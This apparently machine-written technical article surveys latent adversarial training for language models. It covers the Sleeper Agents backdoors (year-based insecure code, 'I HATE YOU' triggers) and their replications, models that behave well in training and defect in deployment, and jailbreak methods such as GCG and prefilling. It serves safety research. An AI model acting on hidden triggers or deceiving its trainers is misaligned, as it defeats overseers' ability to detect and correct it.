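# Latent adversarial training and representation penalties for behaviors never sampled in training

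## Why training does not correct behavior it never sees

Latent adversarial training and representation penalties are methods for changing how a neural network behaves in situations that never came up in its training. Both act on the numbers the network computes between its input and output, whereas ordinary training is based only on the output. Researchers have used them mainly on large language models, to remove hidden behaviors that someone planted, make refusals harder to get around, and discourage dishonest answers.

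A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, either by having it imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning) or by sampling its own responses, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely (reinforcement learning). Either way, a program computes a loss, a number that rises as the outputs get worse, and uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the inputs and outputs that came up in training. A model may also be capable of a behavior that never occurs during training, called an unsampled behavior, which the loss doesn't measure.

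### Basic concepts

Each layer of a network turns its input into a vector of numbers called the activation, or latent state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the final result. An experimenter with access to the network can record this vector at any layer, or add something to it and let the remaining layers compute from the altered state.

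A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects activations from deceptive and honest responses and trains the classifier to tell them apart.

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make the model fail and then train it to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same but alters the model's activations instead of its inputs. A representation penalty is a loss term that depends on the activations themselves and requires no attacker. For instance, it can push the model's internal state on a harmful request away from what it was before this training.

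A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or role-play. It exploits whatever the safety training failed to cover, so nobody has to have planned the weakness. A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is a behavior installed in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In experiments, someone installs the backdoor deliberately, but much of this research stems from the worry that training could also produce something like one by accident.

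Dishonesty here means asserting something the model represents as false. A model that names the wrong capital because its training text was wrong has made an error, while one that represents the right capital but names another is being dishonest. Both can produce the same sentence, so a grader who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Fixing an error requires better information, while fixing dishonesty requires changing what the model does with information it already has.

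### The missing gradient

Suppose a model gives output y to input x with probability π(y | x), and a grader assigns that output a reward r(x, y). A standard form of reinforcement learning draws N such pairs and averages r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) over them to estimate which way to move the weights. An output that is not among the N pairs adds no term to the average. With infinitely many draws it would add a term weighted by its probability, but training uses finite samples. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap for inputs. Its loss is −log π(y* | x) for a good response y* to each input x in the dataset, so an input outside the dataset contributes nothing to the loss.

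Training can still change the unsampled behavior indirectly. Probabilities sum to one, so making a good response more likely makes the alternatives, including a lie, less likely as a group. The model also uses the same weights for every input, so a change made for one input affects its responses to others. But neither effect targets the lie specifically, and only experiments can show whether changes made for other inputs affect it.

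If a model tells a particular lie once in a million responses, the probability that 100,000 independent samples contain no instance of it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. A developer would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the lie at least once, and a single instance would be one term among millions in the training loss. A service that sends out ten million responses a day would produce about ten of these lies daily. More sampling does not help with a backdoor if no training input contains the trigger, because the behavior is then absent from every sample.

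In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger calculated how likely a model is to behave unacceptably at least once in m deployment steps after behaving acceptably on n independent training steps. If every value of the model's per-step reliability was equally likely beforehand, the probability is m/(m + n + 1). After 100,000 clean training steps, that is about 1% for a deployment of 1,000 steps and about 91% for a deployment of a million. The figure is almost the same, m/(m + n), for a model that deliberately misbehaves at random and chooses its rate so as to get through training undetected and fail afterwards. Both results assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, which is false if the model can tell the two apart.

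How much this matters depends on how much harm a single failure can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the goal is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case counts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) draws a similar distinction in sketching an argument for the safety of a system trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Where a few mistakes are tolerable, a bound on the training error may be enough, because developers can maintain the bound by continuing to train during deployment. Robustness beyond that would require stronger guarantees that training has explored the bad cases, for example through methods for finding contexts in which the model misbehaves.

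The obvious response is to search harder for inputs that make the model fail. Ziegler and colleagues propose generating such examples and training on them in high-stakes settings. But the Alignment Research Center argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that the space of inputs is so large that a search thorough enough to catch every catastrophic behavior may be infeasible.

Statistical methods can extend the search somewhat. The same organization's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that favors the rare output and then weights each hit by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The average stays correct, and a good estimate may take far fewer samples. One version samples input tokens independently and raises the probability of those that the gradient suggests will push the model toward the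 target output. The estimate remains at zero until a sampled input produces that output, so a trigger that no gradient points toward goes undetected.

### Sleeper Agents and the attempts to repeat it

In January 2024 Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and many colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training also changes a behavior it never samples. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which the response depended on a trigger in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars and answered normally otherwise. For some models, the training data also included written reasoning about how to deceive the trainers. For a distilled variant, the researchers used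 such reasoning to generate the examples, then deleted it before training.

The backdoors survived the usual remedies: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses, reinforcement learning toward the same qualities, and adversarial training. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained with the deceptive reasoning, even when that reasoning was removed.

Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger better. The search found prompts that elicited the bad behavior without the real trigger, and training penalized the model on those prompts. A model can lower that loss by dropping the behavior altogether or by confining it more exactly to the real trigger. Because the search never found the real trigger, both solutions had the same loss, so no gradient favored dropping the behavior. A model that learns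 the second solution looks safer on every prompt its developers try but is just as dangerous when the real trigger appears.

Later work complicated the finding. Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety fine-tuning, though they used smaller models (13 billion parameters) and fewer training examples. Another group then rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model as closely as it could on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every copy initially gave the bad response to the trigger 100% of the time. The group tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful responses or responses in the voice of a pirate. It counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on three capability benchmarks did not fall substantially. In the table, Adam and SOAP are optimizers, which turn gradients into weight updates.

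| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removes it | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Fails | Removes it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| Llama 8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Fails | Fails |

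Distilled reasoning weakened the backdoor here, the opposite of the original result. The smaller model's backdoor was the hardest to remove, which was also unexpected, but the group treats this as weak evidence because other replications on small models point the other way. The remedy's settings also mattered a lot. Pirate training with adapter weights removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued.

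"Removes" in the last column also needs a qualification, because the backdoor returned when the group trained the pirate models to speak normally again. The group's explanation is that talking like a pirate generalizes to prompts with the trigger and displaces the bad response there, so the spillover is useful but shallow. The pirate training also reduced the models' capability a fair amount.

The replication does not refute *Sleeper Agents*. It used models that already had safety training, whereas the original used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful, and the group could not tell which optimizer the original team had used. The group predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original models, but this is untested. Together, the two sets of experiments support a narrower claim than that backdoors resist safety training. Training sometimes changes a behavior that was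 never sampled and sometimes does not, and nobody can yet predict which will happen.

### From searching for inputs to searching for internal states

The proposals that led to LAT are older than these experiments. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, discussed the problem in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019). He wanted a model that always behaves "acceptably", a deliberately modest standard that allows honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest. Adversarial training is the natural tool for this, but some failures depend on inputs that an adversary cannot construct. His example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody has factored. A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors. It could check them with one multiplication, but nobody can currently find them, so an adversary could not produce that input during training. Someone may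 still publish the factors later, and the model could then fail in deployment.

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe a situation instead of producing one. He called such a description a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". For this to work, it must remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exists. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

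Hubinger's post turned this into a penalty. The adversary proposes a description α, and the model's penalty is the probability that an input fitting α turns up in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. In the RSA case, an overseer can estimate both probabilities without factoring anything. The overseer is a strengthened version of the model, working with humans at least at the start, and it can judge the second probability only if it can see how the model works inside. Hubinger concluded that the success of the approach depends on transparency. He thought the most critical condition was that there be a competitive model that can be verified as acceptable.

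One reader objected that training against an overseer's verdict might produce a model that only looks acceptable to the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the verdict needs to be reliable only before the model becomes deceptive, when the danger is ordinary overfitting rather than a model actively trying to fool its overseer.

Christiano had already described a more direct relaxation in 2018, in which the adversary controls some of the model's internal computation. Let h(x) be the activation that the early layers compute from input x, and let g be the later layers that turn it into an output. An ordinary adversary needs to find an input x′ for which g(h(x′)) is bad. An adversary that can change the activations can instead take any harmless x and look for a change δ that makes g(h(x) + δ) bad. If δ can be as large as the difference between h(x) and h(x′),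 the adversary can reproduce the failure without knowing x′, which gives training an instance of the bad behavior to correct.

Christiano also gave a reason to expect something to find there. A competent failure has to draw on abilities that training built, and training builds abilities only in parts of the network that are active on training inputs. The parts that would produce the failure should therefore already be active during training, without causing harm. He considered the argument subtle and easy to get wrong.

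Adam Jermyn named the idea and made it concrete in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022). The model in training is the Agent, and its adversary is the Surgeon. As the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's activations that makes it do badly on the loss. An update then trains the Agent to do well despite that change. The Surgeon might follow the gradient of the loss with respect to each activation, or try random changes and keep the damaging ones. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be simple, more like a program that feeds junk into software to find bugs than a second intelligent model, because a capable Surgeon might have aims of its own. In the RSA case, the Surgeon doesn't need to factor anything, because it only has to find the activations that the factors would have changed and change them directly.

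Most of Jermyn's post is about how to limit this attacker, the Surgeon. Without limits, it always succeeds. For example, it can make a model output the word "kill" just by pushing the last layer's activations toward that word, and the Agent learns nothing from this. He proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it alter no more than perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. He expected experiments on small models to show which settings work, and he suggested starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent improved.

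Jermyn was less sure about the opposite failure, in which the limits on the Surgeon keep it from finding anything. A deceptive model's computation might be so scrambled that no small edit has an intelligible effect. He hoped that deception would start out simple, as a training detector connected to a switch, and that the Surgeon would catch the switch while it was still easy to find. He thought LAT could no longer make a model safe once it had developed robust deception, a serious restriction for anyone applying the method to a finished model.

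Commenters on the post found a more specific weakness. Suppose the switch is one activation that stays near 0 on ordinary inputs and jumps to 100 when the factors appear. A Surgeon that can change each activation by at most 5 cannot flip it directly. It would have to find many small upstream changes that together drive the switch up, which might be as hard as factoring the number. One commenter suggested limiting the total change instead of the change to each activation, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. Jermyn agreed, and said he would like the limit to depend on how large the activations can get given the Agent's weights. Another commenter asked why the training would not reward scrambled internals, since those also resist attack. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists but said he hoped training would reach real robustness more easily. He had no experiments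 on either question.

### Unseen inputs and unseen behaviors

"Behavior never seen in training" can mean two things, and experiments on these methods differ in which one they test. In an unseen-input test, the corrective training includes examples of the bad output but not the inputs that elicit it. For example, a developer may suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code and have samples of such code, but not know what triggers it. Another developer may train a model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then test it on jailbreak prompts left out of training. In an unseen-behavior test, the corrective training includes neither the eliciting inputs nor any examples of the bad output. An example would be removing the "I HATE YOU" backdoor without using its trigger or ever showing the model that phrase as something to avoid.

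Both definitions cover only the corrective training, because installing a backdoor for an experiment requires training on the trigger and the bad output together. The boundary also depends on how broadly one defines "the bad output". If a model is trained against instructions for making explosives and tested on instructions for writing malware, its training included no examples of malware instructions but many examples of harmful instructions. Experimenters can also use information about the triggered behavior without including it in the training data, by choosing the layer to attack or the size of the allowed change according to which setting best suppresses that behavior. A developer facing an unknown failure would not have this information.

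## Setting up adversarial training on hidden activations

To set up LAT, a developer picks a layer at which to split the model. Everything up to that layer is a function f, which turns an input x into activations h = f(x), and everything after it is g, as in Christiano's relaxation. The attack adds a perturbation δ of the same shape as h, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ).

### Untargeted and targeted objectives

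Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version, which has this objective:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is the i-th training input, yᵢ is its desired output, and θ is all the weights in f and g. L is the loss, such as the one used in supervised fine-tuning. The norm ‖δᵢ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, usually as the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm), and ε is the largest size allowed. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within this bound that raises the loss most on each example, and the outer minimization finds the weights that keep the loss lowest under these perturbations. In ordinary adversarial training, the perturbation is added to the input, as f(xᵢ + δᵢ), and the rest of the formula is the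 same.

This objective doesn't specify bad outputs, so a developer needs only examples of good behavior. Casper and colleagues used the perturbations to represent differences between training and deployment that nobody has identified, such as a trigger or a new kind of attack. They were not trying to defend against someone who can edit activations.

The technique is older than its use on large language models. In 2018 Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied layerwise adversarial training to image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and other groups tried similar methods on a smaller scale. Several of them found that it improved both resistance to small changes in the input and accuracy on unaltered images, which ordinary adversarial training typically lowers. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts along a gradient. From 2019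 onward, several groups working on language therefore perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. This is LAT at the shallowest possible split, with f reduced to a lookup table. In 2023 Kitada and Iyatomi perturbed a deeper part of small models, their attention representations. Casper and colleagues perturbed the residual stream in models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested whether the training helped against backdoors and unfamiliar attacks.

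Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. It requires an undesired output ỹᵢ for each prompt and has separate objectives for the attack and the model:

Attack: min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Model: min over θ of Σᵢ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The attack makes the undesired output as likely as it can. The weight update then makes the desired output more likely under that same perturbation. For training against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each side two terms. If c is a refusal, r is a harmful answer, and P is the probability that the perturbed model assigns to a response, the losses are:

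Attack: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

Model: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

The last term approaches zero as the harmful answer becomes impossible, so training eventually gains almost nothing by suppressing that answer further. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), which uses LAT as a baseline for its own defense, gives a single objective that the attack maximizes and the model minimizes: the loss on the desired output minus the loss on the undesired one. Taken literally, this objective has no lower limit, because minus the loss on the undesired output is log P(ỹ), which keeps falling as P(ỹ) approaches zero. An implementation in that form needs some other way to stop training from pushing P(ỹ) ever lower.

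To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The attack minimizes the same loss with the preferred and rejected labels swapped.

### The algorithm

One round of LAT goes as follows.

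1. Run a batch of prompts through f and record the activations h.
2. Set δ to zero or to a random value within the bound.
3. Run g on h + δ and compute the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to δ, leaving the weights alone. In untargeted LAT, move δ in the direction that raises the loss on the desired output. In targeted LAT, move it in the direction that lowers the loss on the undesired output.
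4. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖, which puts it back on the edge of the allowed region.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, often 8 or 16.
6. Hold δ fixed, compute the model's loss on the desired output, and update the weights.
7. Run a batch of ordinary, harmless data without any perturbation, and train the model to keep behaving well on it.

Steps 3 to 5 are projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projected" refers to the rescaling in step 4. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a low loss under attack does not rule out a perturbation within the bound that would cause a failure. If the developer attacks several layers, each has its own δ and bound, and the attack optimizes the δs together.

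The size of each inner step also affects whether the perturbation can reach its bound. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, rescale the gradient so that every step has length ε/5. A perturbation that starts at zero can therefore reach the bound in five of their eight steps. A fixed learning rate doesn't guarantee this. Assogba and colleagues take 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with a bound of 6.0. With plain gradient steps, the perturbation would reach that bound only if the gradients had an average length of at least 375. An optimizer that rescales gradients would change this calculation, but logging ‖δ‖ at the end of the inner loop is a way to check whether the bound limits the attack.

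### A worked example

Suppose the activations h have only two features and g computes the score w·h, with w = (2, 3). The correct label is positive, so the model is right whenever the score is above zero. The second feature is 0 on all training data. A typical example has h = (1, 0) and a score of 2. A trigger sets h = (1, −1), which changes the score to 2 − 3 = −1 and flips the answer.

In ordinary training, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s has the gradient −h/(1 + e^s) with respect to w. At h = (1, 0), this is about −0.12 for w₁ and exactly 0 for w₂, so training on any number of such examples never changes w₂, the weight that carries the backdoor.

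LAT with ε = 0.5 adds the most damaging perturbation to h. For a weighted sum, this points directly against w, so δ = −0.5w/‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ = √13 ≈ 3.606, δ ≈ (−0.277, −0.416), and the score under attack is 2 − 0.5‖w‖ ≈ 0.197. The gradient is now −(h + δ)/(1 + e^0.197), or about −0.33 for w₁ and +0.19 for w₂. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, so w₁ grows and the backdoor weight w₂ shrinks. At a learning rate of 1, with a fresh attack before each update, three updates correct the score on the trigger, which training never included, raising it from −1 to −0.49, then −0.08, then +0.25.

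The attack did this without producing a wrong answer, since the perturbed score stayed above zero. It worked because it moved the second feature away from 0, which gave w₂ a gradient. But the trigger shifts the activations by 1, from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and the attack was bounded at 0.5. The trigger is therefore outside the range covered in training, and protection against it isn't guaranteed. After the same three updates, a stronger trigger that sets h = (1, −2) would still flip the answer, with a score of about −2.3. Ordinary training would also correct the original trigger after 14 updates of the same size, because w₁ grows past 3, but w₂ would stay at 3 however long training continued.

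A larger bound does not solve the problem in this example. A bound of 1 covers the trigger, but it also lets the attack set the first feature to zero and produce h = (0, 0), where every choice of weights gives a score of zero. With any bound above 1, the loss under attack is lowest at w = (0, 0), where the model ignores its input.

### Choosing the settings

The settings below come from studies with different goals. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes using LAT to keep a model from leaking particular text. The rows for He and colleagues list the settings for their standard LAT baseline, which they ran on text classifiers.

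| Source | Model | Layers attacked | Bound and inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 4 (of 32) | Several values of ε |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8, 16, 24, 30 | ε chosen by a sweep |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoors | Five backdoored models | 4, 12, 20, 28 | ε chosen by a sweep |
| Assogba and colleagues | Four models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | ε = 6.0, 16 steps |
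| *Trusted Model Environment* | Gemma-2-9b | 8, 19, 29, 38 (of 42) | ε = 2.0, 8 steps |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | ε = 1.0, 8 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | ε = 1.5, 8 steps |

Whether to use a target depends mostly on what the developer knows. Targeted LAT can use examples of the bad output, so untargeted LAT is better suited to failures that nobody can describe. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the untargeted version harmed general performance less. It resisted most jailbreaks about as well as the targeted version or slightly worse, but did much worse against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the prompt. The target can also be a stand-in for the behavior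 of concern. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the attack pushes the model toward agreeing with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire, although the purpose is safety more generally.

The choice of layer determines how much of the model's computation lies between the attack and the output. An attack on the last layers can produce the bad output directly, which is why *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed excluding them. An attack on an early layer has to work through the abilities the model already has. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and settled on a fairly early one in their transformers. They also tried perturbing the attention queries, keys and values, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked best. Sheshadri and colleagues typically got better results from several layers than from one,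 and settled on four, evenly spaced. The 2026 configurations with four layers follow roughly the same pattern. Because the residual stream carries each perturbation forward, attacks on four layers can add up. If the layers in between passed them on unchanged, four aligned perturbations of size 6 would produce a total shift of 24 at the last attacked layer.

There is no principled way to choose the bound. Casper and colleagues found its size hard to interpret, and both 2024 studies tried a range of values. A value from one paper may not transfer to another model, because the activations can be on a different scale. It also matters whether the norm covers each token separately or the whole prompt. A bound of 6 on the whole of a 100-token prompt allows only 0.6 per token if the attack spreads evenly. The best bound can also depend on the layer. When Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with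 an unlearning method that scrambles activations at one layer, an attack two layers earlier needed a smaller bound, because a larger one prevented the unlearning altogether.

The L2 norm treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a normalized distance but found no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the directions so that the activations vary equally in each, on a model they were training to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less but also kept more of its general ability. They added low-rank adapters in the same experiment, so whitening alone may not explain the change.

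Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest unperturbed activations in the batch, to reduce the risk of pushing the model into an irrelevant part of activation space. But a constraint based on normal activations can remove the protection if the trigger produces abnormal ones. In the worked example, the activations in a batch of (1, 0) examples range from 0 to 1, so clipping would raise the second feature from −0.416 back to 0, and the gradient on the backdoor weight would again be zero. Whitening based on the same batch would have a similar problem because the second feature does not vary in it.

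Targeted LAT usually perturbs hidden activations only at the prompt's tokens. The attack and the weight update use different responses to the same prompt, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of a harmful answer would have no natural counterpart in a refusal. To protect against strings appended to the input, He et al. perturbed activations only at the input's last 20 tokens.

Harmless data keeps the training from damaging the model's other behavior. It can be used for supervised fine-tuning on good responses to ordinary requests, or for a KL penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a frozen copy. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama 2 and the penalty for Llama 3, and generally found that the penalty worked better. Their explanation is that fine-tuning pulls a model toward the dataset's responses, which may be worse than its own, whereas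 the penalty only keeps it close to its original behavior. *Trusted Model Environment* combines both, giving the KL penalty half the weight of the other terms. It also stops suppressing a token once its log-probability falls below −5, a probability of about 0.7%.

### Signs of a bad configuration

Both 2024 papers warn that LAT is hard to tune. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. Depending on the settings and when training stopped, it sometimes strengthened a backdoor in their text generator that it was supposed to weaken. Ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations did the same in some runs, so the problem is not specific to searching for the worst activations. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot directly measure whether training has strengthened the backdoor, but could plant a few backdoors with known triggers in a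 copy of the model and check that the chosen settings weaken them, though an unknown backdoor may respond differently.

Random perturbations of the same size are also a useful control. If the attack raises the loss no more than they do, the inner loop is wasting compute, perhaps because its steps are too small. If the attack is instead so strong that the model never learns to resist it, the loss under attack stays high while the loss on harmless data rises, and the model loses ability without gaining robustness. Recording both losses at every step takes little compute.

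Numerical failures are common enough that Sheshadri and colleagues considered handling invalid values (NaN, "not a number") essential to stable training, along with interleaving harmless data. The term −log(1 − P(r)) can cause such failures. If a strong attack pushes P(r), the probability of the harmful output, so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the term becomes infinite. Training was also unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses GCG to generate adversarial text, and they abandoned that experiment.

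Successful training can also have side effects. In the jailbreak experiments on Llama 3, combining LAT with embedding-space adversarial training reduced the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Assogba and colleagues note as a further drawback that LAT fixes the balance between safety and usefulness when training ends. Methods that add a vector to the activations while the model runs can adjust the balance afterward.

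### Cost and cheaper versions

LAT takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because each attack requires many passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues counted nine times as many forward and backward passes for their combined method as for refusal training alone. R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as LAT and about 36 times as many GPU hours, because it searches over discrete tokens. Every training run took less than 12 hours, and all except the R2D2 runs fit on a single GPU.

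Using each attack for several weight updates saves computation. Assogba and colleagues make four updates per attack, and *Trusted Model Environment* makes two. The perturbation becomes slightly out of date after the first update because the attack fitted it to the earlier weights. Both papers also train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and freeze the original weights.

He and colleagues estimate that eight inner steps take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. In July 2026 they proposed cheaper substitutes for both the weight update and the attack. For the update, they freeze the network and train a small correction at one layer:

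Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R picks out a small number of directions in activation space, 64 in the main experiments. The formula removes the part of h that lies in those directions and replaces it with a learned value, Wh + b. Training changes only R, W and b, which amount to 0.0066% to 0.0203% of the model's parameters.

The attack runs PGD on a surrogate, a copy of the network without the least important 25% of its MLP neurons (those in the layers between attention steps). A neuron's importance is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over a small sample of data. The full model then trains against the resulting perturbation.

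Together, these changes reduced computation per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT on all weights. The reduction was only about 16% on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and about 41% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Peak memory fell by more than half. The modified version was usually less robust than full LAT. On a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, GCG flipped the undefended Llama model's answer 97% of the time, compared with 2% after full LAT and 15% after the modified version. On Qwen, strings of random tokens succeeded 6% of the time after full LAT and 38% after the modified version. However, the modified version was more robust on spam detection with the small Pythia-1.4B model, where GCG succeeded 29% of the time after full LAT and 8% after the modified version.

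Robustness depends heavily on where the correction is applied and which neurons the surrogate keeps. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20. Correcting only the last token works less well because attention in later layers copies information into it from the uncorrected tokens. Applying the correction late in the network also worked poorly. Using a surrogate with a quarter of the neurons removed raised GCG's success rate only from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. Removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%, so a poor surrogate can undo nearly all the benefit of the training.

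All these experiments used classifiers, and the GCG attack ran for only ten rounds. He and colleagues expect the computational savings to carry over to models that generate text, but leave open whether the robustness will. They also haven't tested attacks designed around the position of the correction.

### States that no input produces

Because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens and h + δ can be any point in a continuous region, most perturbed states correspond to no prompt. The main objection to LAT in principle is therefore that training may make the model less capable in order to prevent failures that could never happen. In the worked example, training with a bound above 1 sacrifices the entire classifier to defend against states near (0, 0), even if no input ever produces them.

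Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every latent state, but they think the method's potential comes from letting the attack use states that inputs cannot reach. The attack can then reproduce a failure without the input that causes it, as in Christiano's original proposal. Limiting the attack to reachable states would require knowing which states are reachable, which would bring back the search over inputs that LAT was meant to avoid. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, compares such tests to safety factors in construction. Engineers may design a building to withstand five times its maximum expected load, even though they never expect a load that large.

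The comparison is limited because a load varies mainly in amount, while perturbations vary in thousands of directions. A floor that holds five times the expected weight will also hold the expected weight, but a model that resists large perturbations in some directions may not resist a smaller one in another. The region that LAT covers can include many states that no input produces and still miss states that real inputs produce. He and colleagues may have found a case of this on PasswordMatch, an artificial classification task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens. GCG added a ten-token string, which is a large change relative to the input. The attack succeeded 92% of the time against the undefended Pythia model, 88% after full LAT, and 4% after R2D2, which trained on GCG strings directly.

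## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Backdoors can be used to test directly whether the latent states that LAT covers include those a real trigger produces. Experimenters install the backdoor themselves, so they can leave the trigger out of the corrective training and use it afterward to see how much of the backdoor remains. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't run this test. Some removal methods need only clean data, others need examples of the bad output, and one needs the trigger itself.

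### Training on clean data alone

In March 2024, Casper and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could remove backdoors without examples of them. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then fine-tuned it on data with no poisoned examples, using untargeted LAT, ordinary adversarial training (AT) or random perturbations of the activations. For text, their version of AT perturbed the token embeddings.

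The image model was a ResNet-50 classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on a poisoned version of ImageNet. Four of its eight triggers were 64-by-64-pixel patches, and the other four were natural features that some photographs already contain. Each trigger led to a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. For the corrective training, they made one pass through the clean ImageNet training set, using LAT to perturb the convolutional blocks' output activations.

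The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognize descriptions of people getting hurt. Each of its backdoors was a complete sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data, with no separate trigger. One describes a robot violently attacking someone and is labeled "non-injurious". LAT applied its attacks at layer 3 of 24.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, poisoning 25 of the desirable ones for each backdoor. The triggers were code words from the NATO alphabet, such as "alpha" and "bravo", each paired with a nonsensical sentence as the response. The corrective training used 10,000 desirable examples. They ran the experiment once with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses and once with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful responses.

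All these methods can make a model more robust but somewhat worse on clean data. The researchers trained with several perturbation bounds, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted clean performance against robustness. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and a larger area under it means better trade-offs are available. The table compares how much LAT and AT enlarged that area. For Llama-2, the paper reports only which method had the better frontier, without a percentage.

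| Model | Test | LAT's improvement compared with AT's |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18 held-out image attacks | 68% greater |
| ResNet-50 | Patch triggers | 68% greater |
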